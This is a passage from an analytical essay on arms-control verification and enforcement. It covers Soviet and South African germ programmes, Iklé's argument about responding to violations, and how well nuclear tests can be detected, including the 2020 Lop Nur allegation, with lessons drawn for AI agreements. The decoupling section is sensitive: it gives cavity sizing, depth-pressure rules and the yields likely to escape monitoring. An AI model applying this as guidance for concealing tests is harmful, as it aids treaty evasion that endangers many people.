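Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. American and British teams visited some of the sites in January 1991, but their hosts had hidden much of the evidence. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, then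 published findings from tissue samples that they had hidden from the security police since 1979. Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on a single day in early April. Most were in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and sheep and cattle had died further along the same line. His team published the result in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

Almost every restraint that does not depend on detection failed in the Soviet weapons program. Planners thought the weapons would be useful. Their secrecy suggests they knew the work would look shameful, but it also protected them from the shame. Tens of thousands of people took part, and many saw only a small piece of the work or believed the cover story. The state could imprison anyone who talked, and no Soviet court would have enforced the convention against the army. The pathologists followed a professional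 norm at great personal risk, but even they could only preserve the evidence until the Soviet government was gone.

### What the other parties' record is worth

Besides the Soviet Union, South Africa is the clearest proven case among the parties. It joined the convention in 1975 and ran a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, from the early 1980s. Much of what is publicly known about the programme came out at the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's hearings in 1998, after apartheid had ended. Iraq also built germ weapons in the 1980s, but it had only signed the convention and did not ratify it until 1991.

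How well the treaty has held depends on what share of secret programmes come to light. Only two of its nearly 190 parties are proven to have cheated, which is apparently an excellent record for a treaty that nobody inspects. Those two cases suggest about four programmes in all if half come to light, and about twenty if one in ten does. No one knows the true share, but full accounts of the known cases appeared only when the government responsible was collapsing or had lost power, so the programmes of governments that survive are probably harder to find. The US State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today. Both deny it, and outsiders cannot settle the matter.

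Most parties have probably kept the ban anyway. Many have no enemy against whom germ weapons would help, and many lack the money or specialists to make them. Downs and colleagues would expect this explanation, since the convention requires almost nothing of such states. It also required little of the United States, which had already given up its weapons, but a great deal of the Soviet Union.

### Attempts to add verification

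Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to try again, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The United Nations (2026) describes the group's mandate as developing "specific and effective measures", possibly including legally binding ones.

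Progress has been slow. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) listed the seventh session, in December 2025, as the last, but the group has met twice more since that session. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. It is due to report to a conference of all the parties in 2027. Delegates had made headway on a body to review new science but remained far apart on when states may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gave December as the deadline for finishing the work and judged that much remained to be done.

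In September 2025 the United States seemed to change its position. In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), Donald Trump said that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that this came after more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and said little of substance. AI might well help analysts search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But it would not give them access to closed military laboratories, and the Soviet case depended on what was happening inside such laboratories. It would also be hard to determine the purpose of research with software, because early work on a vaccine and on a weapon can look much alike.

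### What this implies for AI

On this view, if outsiders cannot see most breaches of an AI rule, enforcement could rely on the people who can. Researchers might refuse certain work, as many biologists would now refuse to make a weapon. Governments might protect employees who report breaches and make breaches a crime, so that individual managers would risk prison. Laboratories might copy the Pentagon's legal unit and give an independent office the power to stop a training run. However, the Pentagon's unit had a legislature pressing for the limit and could judge a device by physical properties such as its power. An office that had to judge whether a model was deceptive would have a much harder task.

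California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, already forbids large AI developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. That leaves out many engineers who might notice a breach first. Such a law can restrain a company, but it would do little about a secret government programme, where the people breaking the rule also control the police. Staff at AI laboratories in open societies can still resign, travel and talk to journalists more freely than Biopreparat's staff could.

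Meselson's argument partly applies to AI. Thieves can copy a model's weights, so a state that builds a dangerous ability may end up giving it to its enemies. But Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power has no such substitute, and the expected gain might outweigh both shame and habit. AI also inspires less horror than disease. People feared plague long before any convention banned it as a weapon, whereas an illegal training run would seem routine to most of the engineers involved.

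The number of people involved may matter most. Scher and colleagues propose looking for informants among the thousands of people able to do frontier AI research, but a particular breach, such as removing the safeguards from a finished model, might need far fewer people. Even if only 2,000 of the Soviet programme's staff understood its full purpose, more than fourteen years passed before one of them reached the West and described it. On that assumption, a secret project of 20 people would stay hidden for as long, on average, even if each of them were a hundred times as likely to talk. If AI systems did more of the work, the project would need even fewer people.

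## The view that the response matters more than the detection

If one of those 20 people did talk, and brought documents that convinced every expert, other governments would still have to decide what to do. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators had neglected this stage. When he published *After Detection* (Iklé, 1961), American, British and Soviet delegates had spent two years in Geneva negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of their argument was about how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Iklé argued that even an inspection system that caught almost every cheat would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

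### What a violator has to fear

Iklé's RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four possible consequences of discovering a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go beyond this.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget. The injured government might also hold back to protect its other dealings with the violator, perhaps a second treaty or improving relations, since it can no longer prevent the breach. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than a reckless one, and Iklé doubted that they would work without military measures behind them.

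The natural response to a violation is to restore the military balance, but this lets the violator keep what it gained. If a state tests warheads secretly for two years before its rival finds out and starts testing again, the rival is at best back where it would have been without a treaty, while the violator has two years of results. The violator would have gained even more if nobody had found out. Iklé described the cheat's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Ending cooperation, the punishment in the repeated game, is also a restorative measure. It can deter a state that values the treaty, but not one that would be about as well off without it, because L is then close to zero.

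Iklé therefore wanted violators to expect to end up worse off than before the treaty. He argued that other countries should treat a breach as evidence of aggressive intentions and arm themselves in response. To deter violations, they would have to show beforehand that they were ready to make what he called a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and accepting the dangers of a faster arms race. He doubted that they would be ready to do so.

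Some opponents of arms control have taken this as proof that treaties work only between states that do not need them. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, objects that Iklé meant the question seriously and answered it with a programme of political, economic and military measures to deter evasion.

If other governments respond to a detected breach only with probability r, then p × r has to reach the threshold, so p = 0.9 with r = 0.1 deters no better than p = 0.09 with a certain response. Both fall short of the 0.11 in the earlier example, so a government that expected its rivals to catch it nine times out of ten would still cheat. Perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.10, whereas raising r to 0.2 would double it to 0.18. The response also has to last. If governments penalized only half of the breaches they detected, and for only three years, the detection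 rate would have to be 0.82 to deter cheating.

Monitoring does some good even if nobody responds. A cheat who has to hide may have to work more slowly or on a smaller scale, and so gains less. In the formula, monitoring lowers g as well as raising p. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an American laboratory report, counts both the effect of inspections on the value of cheating and their effect on the chance of catching it.

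### Why responses are weak

Doubt about a breach is convenient for any government that would have to respond to it. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. Forty years later, Roberts thought that American evidence had often fallen short of this. The yellow rain affair had damaged Washington's credibility, and in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan without persuading critics that anyone had made weapons there. He added that other governments must find it easier to argue about American evidence than to join in sanctions. An injured government can also have a motive to leave a breach in doubt, because once it announces the breach it must either act or look weak.

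Arguments about evidence can also take the place of decisions. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained in 1983 that the debate over Soviet violations had become "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia". He thought it distracted Americans from the state of their own forces. But the technical questions were sometimes important. A government that ignored them in the case of yellow rain would have punished the Soviet Union on very poor evidence.

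A government may also have good evidence that it cannot show. Publishing a satellite photograph reveals how much the satellite can see, and quoting an intercepted call lets the other side work out which line to stop using. Around 1970 the United States still kept secret that it photographed the Soviet Union from orbit. A paper written at that time for the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, describes a dispute over whether to relax the secrecy about the satellites but not about the pictures. Officials could then have explained how they knew of a breach, but no one else could have checked the evidence.

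Treaties can help by giving the parties a private channel for exchanging such details. In the dispute over Russia's banned missile, War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* argued that an accuser without one can do little more than state that a violation has occurred. Even a good channel informs only the parties, so voters would still have to take the accusation on trust.

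A violator can also proceed by small steps. Schelling, in *Arms and Influence*, compared this to a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and each step is little worse than the one before. A limit on training compute is open to the same tactic. Few governments would start a crisis over a training run 5% above the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, or over the next one, 5% larger again. All-or-nothing prohibitions are less vulnerable to this, but Syria's use of chlorine, a common industrial chemical, after it had joined the ban on chemical weapons shows that a violator can still look for the mildest way to break them.

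Negotiators often think of ending the treaty as the penalty for a violation, but that is far too severe for breaches like these. The NRO paper called it "an almost empty threat", because a government that has spent years securing a treaty will not give it up lightly, and so lesser violations bring no penalty. After Israel and Egypt agreed to a ceasefire in August 1970, for example, the United States had hard evidence of violations but decided not to upset the peace talks, according to the paper.

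The paper's other example fits less well. In September 1961 the Soviet Union openly ended an informal pause in nuclear testing, and Americans still picketed the White House to urge their government not to follow. Yet the United States resumed underground tests about two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The threshold for responding was high, but the breach was large and public enough to meet it.

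Some punishments hurt the country that imposes them. In July 2014 the House Subcommittee on Strategic Forces held a hearing on Russia's missile, *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2014), with Iklé's question as its subtitle. Some Americans wanted to retaliate by leaving that treaty or others. Acton (2014), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, answered that this would damage the security of the United States and its allies without punishing Russia, and he preferred measures that would deny Russia any benefit from its violation. Roberts makes a similar point about germ weapons, since the United States was not going to answer Russian cheating by rebuilding its own arsenal. The victim in the Prisoner's Dilemma can always punish a cheat by cheating too, but real governments often do not want to.

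### Allies, voters and unequal stakes

When several countries have to respond together, each can leave the burden to the others. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four detected violations, the oldest being Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty allowed Germany only a small army, and in the 1920s German officers secretly broke its limits. When others discovered a breach, the German government usually complied as little as it could. It conceded more when Britain and France pressed it together, but the British had some sympathy with German complaints, and by 1927 both countries were tired of enforcement. In 1935 Hitler openly renounced the limits, so detection was no longer an issue, but the Allies responded only with protests.

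Koch and colleagues suggest that the balance of stakes and resolve may matter most. In three of their four cases, the violator cared more about continuing than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The exception was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, over which the United States held out for years until Moscow gave way. They admit that their sample is skewed because they chose only cases of cheating. It therefore cannot show how often fear of a response kept a government from cheating. Even so, they found that this fear had some effect on Germany in the 1920s and Iraq in the 1990s.

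Most members of a large treaty have little at stake in any one breach. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes a general hope, in Washington and even more elsewhere, that if something goes wrong with an agreement "someone else will take care of it".

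A ban on superintelligence might do better in this respect, because its supporters believe a breach would endanger every country. But a government that doubted the danger would see little reason to make sacrifices over a data center in another country.

### Whether exposure brings a response

The formula treats p and r as independent, but critics of Iklé's view can object that they are not. A public discovery puts pressure on governments that would rather look away, because journalists, opposition parties and campaigners ask what they intend to do. A treaty gives these groups a shared standard to point to, and international inspectors can settle facts that nobody would accept from Washington alone. If so, better detection by a trusted body would raise r as well as p.

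Roberts offers evidence for this view. Between 1961 and 2001 the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures, several with their own inspectors or councils for handling suspected breaches. He thought the existence of these treaties was essential in persuading governments to impose harsh terms on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

The same case supports the reply that exposure starts a response more reliably than it sustains one. Within a few years, several Security Council members wanted to resume normal and profitable relations with Iraq. Among the five permanent members, only the United States and Britain kept insisting on full compliance. Roberts also found few examples before 2001 of a violator returning to compliance without regime change. Libya has since done so, giving up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003 while Muammar Gaddafi stayed in power. Two months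 earlier, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya had been seized. Exposure was one of several pressures on Gaddafi, and historians disagree about how much it mattered.

Iraq also shows the danger of raising r without improving the evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly because Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors had convinced them that he still had large stocks of banned weapons. Koch and colleagues report that he had destroyed virtually all of them, most soon after the 1991 war. Governments committed to a severe response will sometimes carry it out against a state that no longer has the banned weapons. Iklé's argument is therefore no reason to neglect detection, and a country preparing harsher penalties needs better evidence than one that plans only to protest.

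Improvements in detection also last longer. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass pointed out that a technical problem, once solved, stays solved, while political will can reverse almost overnight.

### Deciding the response in advance

Agreeing on a response before anyone cheats can make it more dependable. Koch and colleagues want the United States to work out the most likely violations and how it would respond to them before it signs a treaty, and to declare only red lines it is prepared to enforce. They concede that governments may be reluctant to be seen preparing for a partner's bad faith.

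The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by making United Nations sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China, the two governments most willing to trade with Iran, refused to recognise the result and were still free to ignore it.

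Writers on AI agreements have given the response to a breach less attention than monitoring. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, under which the two governments would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the verification methods in eight proposals for AI agreements and treat detection as the endpoint. They say that they do not specify the response or what would make it a deterrent, and they leave open what should trigger it.

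In their scheme, hidden chips that inspectors find are monitored or dismantled. Police could enforce that against a company. If a nuclear-armed government had deliberately hidden the chips, someone would have to make it give them up. The usual restorative measure would be for other countries to resume their own training runs, but that would add to the danger if the ban exists because such training endangers everyone. Other countries would instead have to rely on measures like cutting off the violator's chip supply, wider sanctions, sabotage or force, and the violator would judge beforehand whether those countries would accept the consequences of using them.

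## How small a nuclear test can be hidden

The ban on nuclear tests is a good case for judging the limits of detection, because scientists have spent almost seventy years working out what a secret tester could hide. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. It has not entered into force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and only North Korea has openly tested since 1998.

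### What the stations record

The International Monitoring System (IMS) had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 in February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by a committee of American experts, describes the system's four networks. When complete, they will have 170 seismic stations that record shaking in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations that record sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations that record sound in the air too low-pitched for people to hear, and 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of the radionuclide stations are also meant to measure radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce in large amounts.

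Seismic waves can show that there was an explosion, but usually only radioactive debris or gas can show that it was nuclear. Xenon is useful for this because it reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep up through cracks for weeks after the rock has trapped everything else.

Nuclear tests in the air or under water are hard to hide. The committee thought that in most places the particle samplers would detect an explosion of less than one ton in the air, and an earlier study put the detection limit under water at about one ton. Underground tests are harder to detect, and they are the only kind that the 1963 test-ban treaty left legal, after Washington and Moscow failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need.

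Seismologists catalogue more than 600 earthquakes a day, and mining companies use several million tons of explosives a year, so the main difficulty underground is telling a nuclear test from these other events. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction. This produces strong compressional waves (P-waves), in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves (S-waves), in which the ground moves from side to side. P-waves travel faster and arrive first, so analysts can measure the two separately. A high ratio of P to S suggests an explosion. Depth also helps, because an event more than 10 kilometres down is unlikely to be a bomb.

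For large events, analysts can also compare the waves that pass through the Earth with those that run along its surface, which are relatively weak after an explosion. The surface waves of a small event can't be distinguished from background noise, so analysts depend on stations within about 1,600 kilometres, which pick up rapid vibrations that die out over longer distances.

The CTBTO puts the current capability of the IMS at explosions of about 500 tons or more. The American committee's figures were lower. For a small explosion in close contact with hard rock, in a region where waves travel well, it used the formula

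m = 4.45 + log Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base ten. In Europe, Asia and North Africa, the IMS had a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4, which corresponds to about 90 tons. In countries such as Iran, where the rock weakens the waves, the constant is 4.05 and the same magnitude means about 220 tons. The worst case, poor rock in a thinly monitored part of the world, came to 560 tons, close to the CTBTO's figure. All these numbers assume that nobody has tried to muffle the explosion.

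### How a cavity muffles an explosion

Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND, where Iklé also worked, proposed the method in 1959, during the Geneva test-ban talks. In an ordinary underground test, the crew packs the device tightly into a shaft or tunnel. The explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock, and this damaged zone pushes on the rock beyond it, sending out seismic waves. In Latter's method, the crew would set off the device in the middle of a large empty cavity. Most of the energy would then go into raising the pressure of the gas inside, to as much as 100 times atmospheric pressure. The gas would press on the wall gently enough for the rock to stay within its elastic limit, which means it would give slightly and spring back.

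If the cavity wall stays within this limit, the explosion is fully decoupled. It still sends out seismic waves, but a larger cavity would not weaken them further. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield estimated from distant seismic waves.

Latter also gave a rule for the size of the cavity. Rock withstands squeezing much better than stretching, so the weight of the rock overhead must keep the cavity wall squeezed while the gas pushes outward. The rule limits the gas pressure to half the pressure from that weight, or 0.5ρgh, where ρ is the density of the rock, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. In salt 900 metres down, with a density of 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the weight exerts about 190 atmospheres, so the gas may reach about 95. The gas pressure depends on the energy released per unit of volume, so ten times the yield needs ten times the volume.

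Specialists generally agree that a fully decoupled 5-kiloton explosion at this depth in salt needs a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, though scaling up from the one good experiment gives a figure closer to 85. A 73-metre sphere holds about 200,000 cubic metres. The cheapest way to dig it is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times that volume of fresh water, and the operators would then have to dispose of the brine secretly.

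Even a perfect cavity muffles an explosion's high-frequency waves less than its low-frequency ones. The waves from an explosion are about equally strong at all frequencies up to a point called the corner frequency, and they fade above it. Larger sources have lower corner frequencies. An ordinary 10-kiloton explosion breaks a wide zone of rock, and its waves begin to fade above about 2 hertz. In a suitable cavity the same device acts as a much smaller source, and its waves keep their strength up to about 12.5 hertz. Between those frequencies only the ordinary explosion's waves are fading, so the gap between the two narrows. In calculations that the National Research Council reproduces, the cavity weakens the 10-kiloton explosion's waves by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only 15 at about 10 hertz. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the factor falls to 30 at about 15 hertz and to 10 at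 about 25 hertz. In most of Russia and around the Chinese test site, nearby stations often record waves of up to 20 hertz.

### What the experiments found

Only two nuclear explosions provide much evidence about decoupling. In 1964 the United States exploded 5.3 kilotons in a salt dome in Mississippi, which left a cavity about 33 metres wide. In 1966 it set off a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, in that cavity. The seismic waves looked like those of an explosion of about 5 tons, which is a decoupling factor of about 72. Computer codes had predicted a factor of about 125.

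The Soviet Union ran a larger test in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. It exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across, left by a 64-kiloton explosion in 1971. The 1971 explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 one 4.06, a difference that means the waves were a hundred times weaker. The smaller yield accounts for a factor of 6.4 to 8, so the cavity weakened the waves by a factor of 12 to 15. Computer codes that physicists had adjusted to match Sterling gave a factor of 50 to 65 for the cavity. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 explosion, and news reports at the time described it as a muffled nuclear test.

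The Azgir test shows how quickly the decoupling factor drops when a yield is too large for its cavity, a drop the codes did not predict. This is a problem for anyone trying to hide a test, who has to choose the size of the cavity before knowing how large the explosion will be. Because the Azgir cavity was too small for the explosion, the test does not prove that decoupling fails at several kilotons. Nobody has tried a nuclear explosion in a hard-rock cavity large enough for full decoupling. Chemical explosions in hard rock, none larger than about 10 tons, gave decoupling factors of 20 to 40.

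The National Research Council calls "doubly false" the claim by opponents of the treaty that, because of the factor of 70, a 70-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton test and so escape the monitoring system. By the scaling above, a 70-kiloton test would need a cavity 175 to 205 metres across, and even specialists who worry about decoupling think decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons. The IMS would also easily detect a 1-kiloton explosion, which has a magnitude of about 4.45 in good rock.

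Smaller tests are harder to detect. A 300-ton explosion with no cavity would have a magnitude of about 3.9. A salt cavity that reduced the signal by a factor of 70 would make it look like an explosion of about 4 tons, or magnitude 2.1. In a hard-rock cavity it would look like 8 to 15 tons, or magnitude 2.3 to 2.6. The committee estimated that regional stations had a 10% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 2.2 and a 90% chance at 2.8. A 300-ton test would therefore probably go undetected in salt but might be detected in hard rock.

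The table gives the committee's estimates of the yield, in tons, at each chance of detection. The committee warned against treating these yields as practical limits, because no experiment has produced a decoupling factor of 70 at a kiloton or more.

| Stations and chance of detection | No cavity | Cavity in salt | Cavity in hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional, 10% | 6 | 400 | 100–200 |
| Regional, 90% | 20 | 1,600 | 400–900 |
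| Distant, northern continents, 10% | 40 | 2,500 | 700–1,400 |
| Distant, northern continents, 90% | 90 | 6,200 | 1,700–3,600 |

A government that fears exposure will test at a yield that the stations would probably miss, so the 10% rows are more relevant to a cheat than the 90% figures that treaty supporters usually quote. The 10% yields are roughly a third as large. The risk of detection grows with each test, so a tester with a 90% chance of hiding one explosion has only a 73% chance of hiding three. In the earlier example with g = L, a yearly detection rate of 0.11 was enough to deter cheating. One such test a year gives a rate of 0.10, just short of that threshold, but three give 0.27.

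Cavities have other drawbacks for a country hiding a test. An ordinary explosion melts the surrounding rock, which helps seal in the gas. A decoupled explosion doesn't, so radioactive xenon is more likely to leak through cracks. Salt has fewer cracks, but Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur, the Russian and Chinese test sites, have no thick salt. The Soviet explosions that left salt cavities large enough to fully decouple a one-kiloton test were in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which are now independent. Seismologists know where the remaining cavities are, and earthquakes are so rare there that any tremor would attract attention.

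A cheat might instead try to hide a test among the blasts at a large mine. Miners normally fire their charges in a rapid sequence, because this breaks rock better, and seismologists can tell such a sequence from a single explosion. The committee thought mine blasts could hide a test of at most 10 to 50 tons.

### The quarrel over verification

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed two-thirds in favour. Opponents doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without tests and that anyone could detect cheating. Days earlier, newspapers had reported that the CIA could not measure low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. Supporters replied that the treaty would add monitoring stations and inspections to what the United States already had, and that a test too small to detect would be too small to matter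 much.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that no one could confidently hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working IMS, even with evasion. In 2012 the National Research Council lowered the estimate, judging that a country testing secretly in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection to 10%. At the best-monitored sites the limit was a few hundred tons at most.

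Sceptics such as the American specialists Leith and Turnbull argued in the 1990s and early 2000s that large cavities could hide tests of well over a kiloton. Leith pointed to caverns that engineers had already dug, such as a Norwegian skating arena with a 61-metre span. The National Research Council rejected their case, relying on figures from the seismologist Lynn Sykes, who had calculated the Azgir factor using data from distant stations. The Council also said that such caverns are too shallow. The arena's roof is at most 50 metres below the surface, so radioactive gas from any sizeable test would escape.

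Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had tested secretly in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The committee answered that stations had recorded both. The Kola explosion, of 2.1 kilotons, had a magnitude of 4.6 and was recorded at 47 stations. A Norwegian array recorded the Ukrainian explosion, which was only about 0.3 kilotons, but the public learned what it was from a newspaper in 1992, and seismologists published its time and magnitude a year later. This case therefore supports Turnbull's claim better than the committee allowed, because the recording existed for thirteen years before outsiders could identify it.

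The National Academy of Sciences described a similar case at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Western seismologists, monitoring from distant stations, had documented most of the 340 underground tests there. After the Soviet collapse, they gained access to archives from nearer stations and found 26 more nuclear explosions, mostly below a kiloton. The finding supports both sides, because governments had missed small tests at a site they were watching closely, but closer stations would have caught them.

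Better seismology cannot resolve disputes over the smallest tests. The treaty bans any "nuclear explosion" but does not define the term. The United States interprets the ban as zero yield, meaning no self-sustaining chain reaction, and the State Department says every party to the negotiations understood this. Weapons laboratories have a long history of experiments just above zero yield, called hydronuclear tests. American scientists carried out 46 of them during the testing moratorium of 1958–61, each with a nuclear yield of no more than about a pound of TNT, and President Eisenhower ruled that they were not weapons tests. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, later listed 85 Soviet hydronuclear tests and counted anything below a ton of TNT as a laboratory experiment.

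Distant monitors would record nothing from a hydronuclear test inside a strong steel vessel, and even instruments at the site might not distinguish it from a permitted experiment. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that if Washington insists on testing, the powers could permit and monitor very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons. That would bring the rule closer to what sensors can detect, but it would also legalise much of the testing a cheat might want to do.

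### What a hidden test would be worth

How much this matters depends on what a government could learn from the tests it can hide. Two terms help here. A warhead is one-point safe if its conventional explosive can go off at a single point, as in a fire or a crash, without causing a nuclear explosion. A boosted weapon contains a little fusion fuel, which makes the fission explosion much more efficient. The National Research Council's assessment, in outline, was this:

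| Yield | Chance of hiding it | What an experienced nuclear power could gain | What a newcomer could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Likely to succeed | Safety checks, answers to some design questions | Practice with weapons physics |
| 1–100 tons | Possible, depending on location | Low-yield weapons without boosting | Safety tests, work on designs without boosting |
| 100 tons–1 kiloton | Poor without a cavity, better with one | Proof of compact weapons up to 1 kiloton, some new designs | Better implosion weapons |
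| 1–10 kilotons | Unlikely | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons | The start of work on boosted weapons |
| Above 10 kilotons | None | New strategic weapons | Eventually, full thermonuclear weapons |

The most consequential tests are thus the hardest to hide, so a cheat who keeps p low has to accept a small g. The committee thought that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to field strategic weapons outside their past experience, and that American intelligence and a completed IMS would probably detect those tests.

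The argument is weaker for countries other than the United States. The committee asked mainly whether a hidden test would force the United States to resume testing, and decided that it would not. A new low-yield battlefield weapon might matter a great deal to a neighbour of Russia or China, although the committee noted that Russia could probably build one from old designs without testing. China has tested only 45 times, against more than a thousand American tests, so it may gain more from each additional test. A test ban would also not stop a country that has never tested from building a simple, inefficient bomb, provided it had the uranium or plutonium.

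### The signal from Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to conceal its activities. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the treaty. A Chinese spokesman called the charge completely groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

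The US State Department had already raised concerns about Lop Nur in 2019. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the department complained in its 2020 report that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to Chinese seismic sensors.

Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence for the alleged Chinese test on 17 February. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the test site, recorded a magnitude 2.75 signal. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the signal came from anything but a single explosion.

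The CTBTO's account changed within those eleven days. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and that further analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 GMT. Both were far below 500 tons, and the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, since a tremor too small to classify is not evidence of a test. But Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the events at first.

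The coordinates Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. That is hard to reconcile with a single explosion at Lop Nur. A single explosion is still possible, because locations are unreliable when few stations record an event, and a later wave from the same source can look like a separate event.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, published its own analysis on 19 February. It found strong compressional waves relative to the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. It added that a natural earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one station has good data. Earthquakes send shear waves more strongly in some directions than others, so a single station may lie where they are weak. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

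NORSAR estimated the size at 3 to 15 tons. The committee's formula gives 20 tons for magnitude 2.75, and its version for larger, deeper tests gives about 5, so this much uncertainty is expected. If a hard-rock cavity had reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, NORSAR's range would imply a true yield of 60 to 600 tons. That fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons", but it doesn't independently support the charge, because the calculation assumes a cavity. Events this small are also common, with nearly 400 a day worldwide reaching magnitude 2.75 by the committee's rule of thumb.

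Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but they pointed out that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible marks. They also wrote that Lop Nur suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but the National Research Council found no thick salt at the test site, and Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. Jeffrey Lewis told Michigan Public (2026) that he had found no sign of an explosive test near the site in public seismic data.

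Analysts who agree about the signal draw different conclusions from it. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from a German research institute, calls the seismic evidence inconclusive but urges Germany to take the possibility of a Chinese violation seriously, partly because Beijing has not explained the event convincingly. In OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), an analyst named Zhao takes the charge seriously because secret intelligence may support it and because Lop Nur has been so active. Yeaw would not say whether such intelligence exists. Osugi doubts that a seismic signal near the site is enough evidence, since nobody has announced finding radioactive gas.

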